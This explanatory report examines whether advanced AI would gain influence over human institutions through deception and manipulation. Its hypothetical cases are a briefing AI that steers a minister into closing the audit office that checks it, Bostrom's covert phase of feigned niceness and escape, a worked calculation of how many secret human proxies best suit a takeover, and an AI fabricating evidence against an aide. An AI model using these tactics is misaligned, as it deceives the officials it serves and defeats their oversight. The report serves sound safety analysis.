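# Would an advanced AI use deception and manipulation to gain influence over human institutions?

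## What deception, manipulation and influence mean here

People can gain influence over a government or a company by arguing well, doing useful work and making allies, or by lying, flattering and threatening. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, ask which of these methods an AI system would use if it had goals of its own and the skill to pursue them. Some expect such a system to manipulate its way to power. Others expect it to become a trusted adviser, or to gain more through lawful work and trade than through manipulation. Sceptics think intelligence gives little power over people.

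Suppose a deputy minister has to decide dozens of matters every week that she has no time to study. An AI system reads the files and writes her a one-page briefing on each. The company that built the system trained it to write briefings that officials rate highly. This gave it a slightly different goal from the one the company intended, and it pursues high ratings whether or not the briefings are good. One of this week's briefings is about whether to renew the budget of a small audit office in the ministry, whose staff check the AI's briefings against the original files and report mistakes. If the deputy minister closes the office, the AI's ratings will rise because fewer of its mistakes will be reported.

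### Lying, deceiving, manipulating, persuading

The AI could write that the audit office found no serious mistakes last year, even though the AI's own notes list eleven. That would be a **lie**, which is a statement that its maker represents as false and makes so that someone will believe it. This closely follows the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), except that the traditional definition requires the liar to *believe* the statement is false. Nobody has settled whether AI systems have beliefs, so "represents" is the safer word. An AI that copies a wrong figure from an outdated file is mistaken, not lying. A statement can be a lie even if the deputy minister doesn't believe it.

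**Deception** means causing false beliefs in others because this serves a goal, and it doesn't require a false statement. The briefing could accurately report that the office costs two million a year and delays decisions by nine days, but leave out the procurement error that its staff caught in March. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. If he doesn't, she has only tried to deceive him, because deception has to succeed to count. For an adviser that chooses what to include, omission is probably more useful than lying, because a reader who checks every sentence will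 find each one true.

**Manipulation** is influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, often without their awareness. The AI might put the audit office at the end of a long Friday batch, when the deputy minister only half reads most of what she approves. It might praise her decisiveness whenever she cuts a budget. It might point out small slips in her memory, week after week, until she trusts the briefings more than herself.

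**Rational persuasion** is influencing someone with honest reasons that they can examine and accept or reject. Here the AI would set out what the office costs and what it catches, attach the files, argue that the money would do more good elsewhere, and mention that its own ratings would probably improve. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, includes openness about goals in its definition. If the deputy minister weighs all this and closes the office, the AI has got what it wanted by honest means.

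Philosophers have not agreed on where to draw the line between the last two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes many accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason, typically by staying hidden. That fits the Friday batch but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. Defining manipulation as trickery covers guilt trips, since the target ends up feeling guiltier than the facts warrant, but still leaves out nagging and peer pressure. Defining it as pressure includes those but leaves out the hidden cases. A few philosophers think no definition will ever cover everything people call manipulation. Treating all appeals to feeling as manipulation does not help either, because a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet is not obviously manipulative.

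Framing is hard to judge in briefings because the writer cannot avoid it. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate, yet the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. Likewise, some fact has to come first on the deputy minister's page. An unavoidable choice can still be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a packed subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door. Applying the analogy to an AI's briefing requires knowing whether the AI chose what to put first in order to manipulate the reader, which an outside observer often could not tell.

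Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. A program that tests thousands of page designs and keeps whichever sells most may end up with one that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The definition above depends only on how the influence works, so it covers such a program whether or not the program has intentions.

Experimental researchers do not all classify these terms the same way. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents influencing one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as separate processes. The difference matters when interpreting measurements, because a figure for how "persuasive" a model is usually counts honest arguments together with false ones.

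**Influence** is the ability to change what people or institutions decide. **Power** is the stock of resources, positions and abilities that help an agent reach many different goals. This definition follows *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis of how AI systems might come to disempower humanity. An AI that gets an audit office closed has influenced one decision. It has also gained power to the extent that having nobody check its work leaves it better able to pursue its other goals. Power over people need not harm them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train with their consent and for their benefit.

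Civil servants, lobbyists and courtiers have already used all the tactics in the ministry case. In this report, **ordinary means** are the ways humans already gain influence, whether honest, such as work, trade and argument, or dishonest, such as lying, flattery and blackmail.

### Why a system might seek influence at all

A **misaligned AI** is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Developers can create one by accident, because they train modern systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, as the company in the example rewarded ratings when it wanted good briefings. Or the system may draw the wrong lesson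 from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Goal" here implies no feelings or desires. In Carlsmith's usage, a system has a goal if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner with an objective.

An **instrumental goal** is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The deputy minister's AI "wants" the audit office gone only because its staff lower the ratings, much as a person wants money for what it buys. Bales's account of AI empowerment builds on this idea with two main claims. The first is that some AI systems will choose actions in order to promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. The second is that many of these systems can be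 expected to seek power, since power by definition helps with a great variety of goals. More money usually serves a goal better than less, so a system might not stop at a modest amount. Bales adds that the attempt to gain power could succeed because AI systems may come to outnumber people and outperform them in many fields, and people will already have put them to work in economies and armies.

Bales does not regard this as a proof, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because of doubts about the argument and partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Bales also lists ways the conclusion could fail to hold. In one, training leaves a system with something like firm rules about the means it may use, so it could want the audit office closed and still refuse to lie about it. According to the instrumental argument, a system has a reason to care how a decision comes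 out. A further argument is needed to show that dishonesty is the best way to get the outcome it wants, and much of the disagreement is about that further argument.

Plenty of AI systems could not follow this reasoning at all. Carlsmith describes the kind that could as "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. The examples include scientific research, hacking, business, military and political strategy, and persuasion and manipulation.
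- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify if it isn't choosing its words to promote some objective of its own.
- *Strategic awareness* means that the model of the world is good enough to show what gaining or losing power would lead to. The system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would follow if it resisted being switched off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but fails this test, because its model of the world ends at the edge of the board.

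An APS system need not match humans at everything, but the briefing AI counts as one only if it can work out that closing the office would leave it freer. A cruder system might have learned only that pages critical of auditors score well. It would push the deputy minister the same way this week, but it would not then look for the next office to close.

### Could it, would it, and would institutions let it?

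Whether an AI would gain influence over institutions by deceit depends on whether it could, whether it would choose to, and whether the institutions would let it succeed. These questions correspond closely to three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for humans to lose control of AI: sufficient capability, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI an opportunity to do so.

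Suppose the deputy minister's AI can write a page that sways her nine times out of ten. It still might not write a dishonest one, because its training may have left it averse to false statements, or it may find that honest briefings earn nearly the same ratings with less risk of discovery. If it is willing but clumsy, she may notice the flattery and renew the budget anyway. Even if it is both willing and skilled, it will change only her mind if the law gives the decision to a parliamentary committee that takes evidence from the auditors and never reads the AI's briefings. But if she signs whatever the AI puts in front of her, even a scrupulously honest system will have enormous influence without deceiving anyone.

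For the third question, Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can use to affect the world, and what it is authorized to do. The answer is very different for an AI that only drafts advice and one that can also move the ministry's money, even if the underlying model is the same.

Some experimental evidence supports separating a model's inclination to manipulate from its success in influencing people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants recorded an opinion, talked with a model that was covertly arguing for one side, then recorded their opinion again and made choices with real stakes, some of them financial. A control group read one-sided information cards. In one condition the researchers told the model to use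 particular manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it the same kind of hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or their behaviour. So researchers can't reliably infer a model's influence from how many manipulative sentences it produces, or infer manipulation from a large shift in opinion.

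Bales also points out that even if AI systems acquired great power, humans would not necessarily lose theirs. The most radical losses, such as humanity having no further say in how civilisation develops, would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and Bales considers the case for expecting that speculative.

### An AI acting for itself, and an AI in someone's hands

In a variant of the example, a software firm whose products the auditors keep criticising gains access to the briefing system and instructs it to argue for closing the office. The deputy minister could read the same page, word for word, and make the same decision, but the goal would be the firm's and the AI would be its instrument, like a forged letter. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, distinguishes people's use of AI to deceive or persuade from influence that no human intended.

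In the typical persuasion experiment, a researcher tells the model which side to argue and measures how far people's opinions move. This is good evidence of ability, because a model that can shift opinions on instruction could presumably do so for its own goals. The experiment gives no information about whether the model has such goals or would pursue them this way. Even the condition in the DeepMind study where the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate shows only which methods the model uses once somebody has supplied the goal.

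Some cases fall between the two. Researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, and Bengio and colleagues report a worry that a small group could use this to covertly steer highly capable models, though nobody has established that this is feasible in practice. To the deputy minister, an AI with a planted objective would look exactly like one acting for itself. Products that companies tune to keep people engaged also fall in between, because some of them foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs though nobody intended this.

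### From a list of superpowers to a working adviser

The question took roughly its present form in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* listed abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* give six of these "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it preferred. Making money was also on the list, so lawful ways of gaining power have been part of this literature for as long as dishonest ones. An AI that lacked social skills could acquire them if it were good enough at AI research.

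In 2014 no machine could sustain a conversation with a government minister. Now hundreds of millions of people deal with AI-generated content every day, and governments have begun to use AI in their work. AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, can research a person, buy things and contact third parties. Bengio and colleagues note that such an agent could order presents for someone it was trying to influence, or blackmail them, and that its influence could grow as people rely on it more for advice. Klenk attributes part of that reliance to how these systems encourage people to experience their output as if a person had produced it. Users may defer to a system's "judgments" even when they know it understands nothing.

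## The case that AI would win power by manipulating people

The argument that an AI would manipulate its way to power runs roughly like this:

1. Influence over people helps with almost any goal, so an AI with goals its developers did not intend would have a reason to seek it.
2. Social skill is a skill like any other, and a machine could become better at it than the best humans.
3. Humans have taken over whole states, largely by persuading and organising other people.
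4. So an AI more capable than those humans could take over a state as well, and if it had such goals it would.

The first premise is the instrumental argument that Carlsmith and Bales examined, applied to influence over people. The other premises come from writers who disagree about how skilled the AI would have to be, and some of them doubt that this would happen even if it could.

### Bostrom's covert phase

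Social manipulation is one of Bostrom's six "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8* counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine that could outtalk any single politician would not qualify if parties, newspapers and intelligence services could outmanoeuvre it together.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work, its abilities rise very quickly, and it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks. Third, it prepares covertly: it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, it pretends because programmers who knew its intentions might shut it down.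 Fourth, the AI is strong enough to act openly, and it might begin by killing the humans who could oppose it.

An AI in the covert phase may not need to say anything false to deceive people. The deputy minister's briefing system could write excellent, accurate briefings throughout this phase and still be deceiving her if it wrote them to make her wrongly believe it was safe. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

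In this account, the AI is already far more intelligent than any human before it has to fool anyone, and deception mainly buys it time. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the premise that a newly superintelligent system has the means to bring any resources on earth, humans included, under its control. Another premise is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system's abilities leave its final goals largely open, so greater intelligence would not correct a goal that nobody intended. For someone who doubts the first premise, the AI's use of deception adds little to the argument. Later versions of the case rely on much weaker assumptions.

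### Hitler as a lower bound

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a layman's introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, defends the second and third premises together. Alexander argues that an AI need not resemble the nerdy human people tend to picture, brilliant with technology and hopeless with people. Persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, "but it's still a skill", and a vastly more intelligent system might equal or surpass the charming sociopaths who win followers without normal human emotions. In his account, Hitler used oratory and an understanding of people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent, and he sees no reason why a superintelligence with far more skill would do worse.

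Alexander calls Hitler a lower bound on how bad a superintelligent persuader could be. Alexander's equivalent example for programmers is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified designer of Bitcoin, who turned one post on an internet forum into a multibillion-dollar fortune. Alexander also considers the objection that a single AI would be helpless, like a person dropped among lions with nothing to build weapons from, and replies that the AI would have all of human civilisation around it to work through.

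The lower-bound argument assumes that someone with more skill *in the same position* could achieve at least as much. Hitler had a body, a war record, a private army and the ability to hold office, and an AI has none of these. He also conquered most of continental Europe with an army, so his oratory contributed only indirectly, through the people who were willing to fight for him. The example shows that extraordinary social skill can help a person gain great power, but to gain as much, an AI would have to get people to do whatever it could not do itself.

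How much skill would that take? Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, sets the bar well below Bostrom's. A superhuman persuader is meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. The comparisons are with Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai, Mao's premier, at diplomacy, and Linch stresses that the AI need not be a hypnosis machine. (Alexander did float the idea of a pattern of buzzes and hums that makes anyone who hears it obedient, but admitted that it sounded silly.)

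Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to cover lies, emotional pressure, misleading selections of true facts, and changing what people expect *others* to do. Suppose three generals would each join a coup only if the other two did. An adviser visits each of them and says that the other two are in. The first general hears something false, but once he commits himself, part of what the second general hears is true. By evening all three have joined, though none of them has changed his opinion of the government. Institutions depend on beliefs like these, so a modest advantage in persuasion could have very large effects if used in the right place.

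Current systems are not at that level. Linch judges them more persuasive than professionals in short laboratory conversations but less persuasive in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no sign of such power outside the laboratory.

Superhuman social skill may also come late. A reader commenting on the post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which defends the manipulation argument, suggests that evolution optimised human minds heavily for persuading one another, because this affected who had children, and hardly at all for mathematics. Machines would then overtake people at mathematics long before they did at persuasion. Another commenter replies that an AI able to simulate a person accurately could try many approaches on the simulation and keep whatever worked. But the simulation would have to match how real people respond, and checking that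 takes time. Linch has also come to think superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

### Acting through human proxies

An AI that cannot hold office could gain power by helping a person who can. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate in which its author and a friend ruled out faster routes to power, such as new self-replicating technology. It proposes that an AI could find a human proxy to act on its behalf and help that person seize control of a country. It would be more realistic for the AI to back many such people, drop those who got nowhere and give more help to those who made progress.

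The author thinks dictators had enough power, though critics might reply that even they never fully took over, because they had to work within a political economy and other people constrained them. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. An AI with that much control could have people build the infrastructure that would let it do without them. One commenter asks what an AI would do with its power if it could not yet run a civilisation on its own. Another answers that it would convince everyone that the safety problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work.

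The author expects recruits to be easy to find. Some users have already become so attached to chatbots that they act against their own interests. The history of religion gives less support to this expectation, since adults rarely convert and most religions have grown through births, conquest or adoption by rulers. The author replies that if adults proved too hard to recruit, an AI could start with children, as religions have.

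A far smaller group might be enough if it included the head of an AI company. The author thinks such people would be unusually receptive, because the job selects for those who expect AI to turn out well, and everyone is biased towards what they helped create. The company's models write code that runs almost everywhere, so an AI that controlled the company could put spyware into other people's systems. It could also use chat windows to reach the company's users, almost a billion by the author's count.

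One commenter imagines a more modest scenario, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable AI that isn't especially clever. They might win it the favor of a politician who normally avoids computers, or discredit people who wanted to act against it. The AI would mostly be a rallying point. Five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted one another through the AI, could do things that none of them could do alone.

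None of these versions explains why a proxy would stay loyal. The author expects AI surveillance to help future dictators deal with subordinates who pursue their own interests, but the AI would have the same problem with the dictator. Once he had an army and control of the data centres, he could have the system retrained or switched off. Similarly, the conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 wrongly thought they could control him.

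*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a small group controls a superhuman AI and uses it to seize a country. The steps are the same as in the usual account of AI takeover, and the only difference is whom the AI serves. During a coup, an outsider might not be able to tell whether the AI was using a human as its proxy or the human was using the AI as a tool, and the human and the AI might themselves disagree about this.

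### What the dictators prove

Alexander's argument and the post's both rely on people who succeeded, which is a badly skewed sample. Their examples show that the method can work, but not how often, because nobody knows how many equally gifted speakers ended up in prison, in exile or in obscurity.

The winners also had help from events. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. The Depression began between those elections, and Hitler had not improved enough as a speaker to explain the rise. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity. The post concedes that Bonaparte looks more like an opportunist than a planner.

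The author first replies that luck cannot be the whole explanation. Most of these men were unusually open about wanting power and pursued it with ingenuity, and Lenin and Hitler set out their plans in writing years before they carried them out. Conscious scheming on that scale is very rare in the general population and much less rare among dictators, which the author takes as evidence that scheming helped them gain power. It is some evidence, but wanting to win is also far more common among lottery winners than in the general population, because people who don't want to win don't buy tickets. The post doesn't compare schemers who succeeded with those who failed to see whether the more skilful ones did better, which would be necessary to separate skill from luck.

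The second reply, that an AI could wait for a crisis or cause one, is more persuasive. Lenin failed for years until an opportunity came, and an AI could do the same. The author notes that much of Leninism is advice on how to destabilize a society. An AI may have little need to do this, since the spread of AI could itself strain institutions as much as they were strained in the early twentieth century, for example by causing mass unemployment.

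Waiting would still be harder for an AI than it was for Lenin, whose goals stayed the same in exile. Developers retrain their models and replace them with newer ones, often within a year. An AI with a ten-year plan would have to get its goals into its successors or copy itself somewhere beyond its developers' reach, and either step could reveal its plan. Causing a crisis would be even riskier, because the people who start a revolution are often not the ones who end up governing.

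### A hundred proxies

If success is partly luck, an AI can improve its odds by making many attempts. Suppose it backs a hundred people, each with an independent 1% chance of taking power. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The 1% figure is illustrative, not an estimate.

Using more proxies also raises the risk of exposure. Suppose each proxy has a 5% chance of exposing the whole scheme by boasting, quarrelling with the AI, or keeping careless records. The chance that none of the hundred does so is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If exposure is independent of success, the chance that at least one proxy takes power and none exposes the scheme is about 0.4%.

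| Proxies | At least one takes power | Nobody exposes the scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 95.0% | 0.95% |
| 18 | 16.5% | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

On these figures, a secret takeover is most likely to succeed with about eighteen proxies, and even then it fails more than nine times in ten. Shifting support to the proxies who were doing well would improve the odds, but it would also leave a growing number of disappointed people who knew something about the plan.

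These results depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose that governments fall only in a worldwide crisis, that such a crisis has a 10% chance of happening, and that each proxy has a 10% chance of succeeding if it does. Each proxy's overall chance is still 1%. But there is a 90% chance that no crisis happens and every proxy fails, so the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to 10%. Correlation can also help the AI. If one security agency has a 5% chance of learning to recognise the AI's methods everywhere and otherwise never notices them, the AI's chance of avoiding exposure is 95% instead of 0.6%. A hundred campaigns that all took advice from the same system would probably resemble one another, so their successes and exposures would be far from independent.

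How much the AI loses when a proxy is exposed matters just as much. If each exposed proxy brings down only himself, the AI loses about five of its hundred, and its chance of at least one success falls from 63.4% to 61.5%. Underground movements organise in small cells for this reason. An AI could keep its proxies from knowing about one another, and perhaps from knowing what they were working for. But the police have to find human conspirators one at a time, whereas a company that discovered what its model was doing could switch off every copy it hosted. Copies that had escaped to other machines would survive, and the whole scheme might too if a proxy already held power when it was exposed.

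### The efficient market for power

The friend in the debate thought the author was underrating everyone else. The friend saw power as much like an efficient financial market, where few easy profits remain because other traders have already taken them. Ambitious people are always looking for easy routes to power, their rivals are watching them, and a trick that works once is harder to repeat. A society is also harder to attack than computers running the same software, which can all fall to the same attack overnight, because people notice that something strange is going on and push back.

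One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. A commenter replied that the world would close the stock markets before it tolerated that, and anyone who wanted to buy shares would have to turn up on the trading floor and sign on paper. Pushback this drastic could take away the AI's advantage, provided that people noticed in time what it was doing.

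*my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a small test of something like this, run mostly for fun. The writer opened a question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" while inviting users to argue, bribe or pester for a "yes". A couple of hundred traders took part, and one threatened to cut off his toes. The writer concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back, and each side could match the other's bribes.

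But the writer gave in, which weakens this as evidence for the friend's view. When the market opened, the writer put the chance of settling the question as "yes" at about 20%, but did so after a month of comments, about $4,000 in donations to charity and a personal appeal from one persistent trader. One person's account of a low-stakes game can't settle much, but it shows that vigorous opposition can still lose. A commenter adds that some kinds of influence get stronger as they spread. When a group urges someone to drink, each person who joins in makes others more likely to do the same, and social movements can grow in the same way.

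*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that something like an efficient market for power has existed, but argues that it has not withstood political geniuses in times of crisis. Revolutions are common, and some dictators have kept power until they died. These examples answer the claim that societies always adapt in time, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that societies *usually* do, because they are selected from cases where someone won power.

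Another reply is that human institutions may be too slow. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar points out that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds and levels of ability, and that they may not carry over to vast AI workforces. A parliament that needs six months for an inquiry can keep up with an ambitious minister, but it might not keep up with an AI system that changes tactics every day. But the system's opponents would have AI systems too. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, suggests that competition between AIs could limit how much any one of them gained, but that a slightly better system might turn each gain into more money and information until it was far ahead of the rest. The efficient-market objection is much stronger if the rival systems are roughly equal.

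### From could to would

Even if an AI could take over a state in this way, it would still have to prefer manipulation to its other options, which the argument barely addresses. The post uses the dictators to show that this path exists, but says it is not the expected one, because an AI would probably have far quicker paths to power. Linch disagrees, and considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover.

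The third premise also groups together two kinds of skill. "Persuading and organising" includes both lying to three generals and finding out what people want and arranging for them to get it. Binder's example of the second is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, persuaded senators to swap them so that more of them got the assignments they valued, and collected favours in return. He also cajoled and harassed his colleagues, but the deals were good for the people who made them, so he could win their votes by showing them how they would benefit. Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson but dealt with him anyway, so he had much less to fear from exposure than an AI with a hundred secret proxies would.

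## The case that AI would gain influence as a trusted adviser

On the trusted-adviser view, an AI would get most of its influence by earning trust through good advice, and would not need to be an exceptional talker. The senators who traded committee seats with Lyndon Johnson knew he wanted something from them, but people who ask an AI for advice mostly assume it wants nothing. If it has been right for a year, they have little reason to question that assumption.

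Rushing (2026) makes this case at length in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*. Rushing works on AI security at Redwood Research, according to a MATS profile page, *Cody Rushing*. The argument concerns AI systems taken from AI 2027, a forecast of how powerful AI might arrive. These systems outperform people at every task that can be done remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold. Rushing thinks most people who act out the scenario in tabletop exercises underestimate how persuasive such systems would be. Rushing assumes that the AI is trying to make officials believe particular falsehoods, either because a foreign state has tampered with its training or because it seeks power. Rushing therefore addresses whether such an attempt would succeed, and gives no reason to expect one.

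### How a false claim gets through

Rushing's example is a busy politician whose AI tells her that a longtime aide is secretly undermining her. She had earlier dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. Her state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. She concluded that she should listen when it disagrees with her.

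The AI then warns her about the aide. Her chief of staff has noticed that he is hardly ever at work. Graphs in a think tank's report show that his foreign-policy advice has been consistently wrong. Constituents email about the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the evidence on his side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find. It fabricated the report and some of the emails, but all this reaches her over a month, mixed in with a lot of good advice. Rushing says she was "never even going to try" to spot the lie.

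For this to work, the AI has to give good advice for a long time, and the politician and her staff have to come to depend on it. She also has to get her reports, letters and news through the AI. Then a rare false claim can look like everything else it has told her.

An AI in something like Bostrom's covert phase would give good advice, just as an honest one would. Suppose someone taking an AI's advice initially thinks it 50% likely that the AI is capable and honest, 40% likely that it is incompetent, and 10% likely that it is capable but waiting for a chance to mislead her. A year of excellent advice rules out only incompetence. She should now think the AI 83% likely to be honest, but the chance that it is waiting to mislead her has also risen, from 10% to 17%.

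Checking its claims at random would not help much either. An AI that makes twenty factual claims on each of 250 working days makes 5,000 in a year. If one of them is a lie, the AI is still 99.98% accurate, and if she checks one claim in twenty, she has a 5% chance of checking the lie.

People who depend on an AI check its claims even less often. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, warns that people who treat these systems as assistants or colleagues might come to trust and defer to them. Rushing adds that officials who distrust a very capable AI will work more slowly than rivals who trust it, and will lose out to them. This is probably overstated, because an official who verified only the claims that would lead her to dismiss or appoint someone would lose very little time. But she would have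 to recognise those claims, and a passing remark about an aide's absences doesn't look like something that could lead to a dismissal.

### How far governments already use AI

Rushing argued in January 2026 that government adoption of AI was well under way, in reply to the objection that governments adopt technology too slowly for a dishonest AI to have many officials to advise. Later figures support Rushing's claim, at least for the United States. When the second Trump administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the Department of Defense used generative AI tools. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's statement on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that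 about half a million seemed to be using generative AI nearly every day.

Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher count from another briefing that month. The two counts are inconsistent, but by either one, more than half the department has tried GenAI.mil. The platform began with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon has since added ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Pentagon also plans to put the most capable models on its secret and top-secret networks.

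What officials let AI write is a better measure of trust than how many people use it, because someone who has an AI reformat a spreadsheet isn't deferring to it on anything that matters. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives an example from June. A member of Congress who has never used a chatbot may therefore be relying on AI-drafted text to oversee the armed forces.

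Congress has been more cautious about its own offices. Senate staff can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not more advanced tools, according to McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, a report for NPR. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, adds that the Senate's Sergeant at Arms approved three chat products in March, and that Senate policy bars tools that can access internal drives, email or staff chats on their own. This rule makes it harder for an AI to filter what a senator reads, since a chatbot can't sort through her inbox. But it could still filter her letters if an aide pasted them into the chatbot and asked for a summary.

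### Would officials believe it, and would anyone correct them?

Another objection is that people are stubborn about things they would rather not believe. Rushing answers that people judge a claim largely by things other than its content, such as whether the source has been right before, what colleagues and authorities think, how often they hear it, and whether it suits their interests and self-image. An AI that had advised a whole office for years could affect nearly all of these. It could present almost any request as good for a politician's constituents and her re-election. A person's willingness to check the claim would be the hardest for it to exploit, but Rushing expects that most officials wouldn't check.

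This works better for some claims than for others. A politician with rivals already watches for disloyalty, so she would need little persuading to believe a warning about an aide. She would be harder to persuade of a claim if accepting it meant losing her seat, and Rushing isn't sure that an AI could always appeal to self-interest. Rushing expects such an AI to persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", but not that 1+1=3.

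The aide would have every reason to speak up, but Rushing doubts that this would be enough. The AI might keep his message from her or summarise it unfavourably, and if he managed to see her in person, she would probably treat what he said as one argument against many. Rushing also points to tobacco executives, who kept saying that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. The comparison fits the politician poorly, because the executives were protecting their profits, and internal documents later showed that their companies knew far more than they admitted. Much of that history is therefore about lying rather than misplaced trust.

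A reader's comment under the post describes a closer case. Police in the West Midlands of England banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly on the evidence of an earlier visit to Britain by the Israeli team that an AI had made up. The force acted on the false claim, much as Rushing would predict, but the error came out afterwards and the police chief resigned. Nothing suggests that the AI was pursuing a goal of its own. An AI with such a goal would presumably choose a lie that is harder to check. Rival AI systems might catch some of those lies, if they were willing and able to.

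### Persuasion without a false statement

Rushing suspects that an AI would often not need to lie outright, because it could highlight some evidence and ignore the rest, but admits to not having defended this in depth. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow had already shown in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that choosing the evidence can sway even a listener who knows exactly how it was chosen. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and a judge decides whether to convict. The same numbers fit the politician and her aide.

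Suppose she thinks the aide 30% likely to be disloyal, and will dismiss him if that figure reaches 50%. The AI wants him gone whether he is disloyal or not. It can choose which inquiry to run, but it has to report the result truthfully. If it runs no inquiry, she keeps him. If it runs one that always uncovers the truth, there is a 30% chance that she dismisses him.

The AI can do better with a cruder inquiry. Suppose it checks whether the aide has met privately with her rivals. Out of 100 such aides, 30 are disloyal, and all of them have done so. So have 30 of the 70 loyal ones, for innocent reasons. The check therefore incriminates 60 aides, half of them loyal. An incriminated aide is as likely to be disloyal as not, which is just enough for her to act, so she dismisses all 60.

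She could know all these figures and still do the same. She correctly believes that an incriminated aide is 50% likely to be disloyal, so the AI has neither lied to her nor deceived her. But the inquiry has not helped her. Out of every hundred aides, she would have kept 30 disloyal ones without it, and with it she dismissed 30 loyal ones instead. Her 50% threshold implies that she considers these mistakes equally bad.

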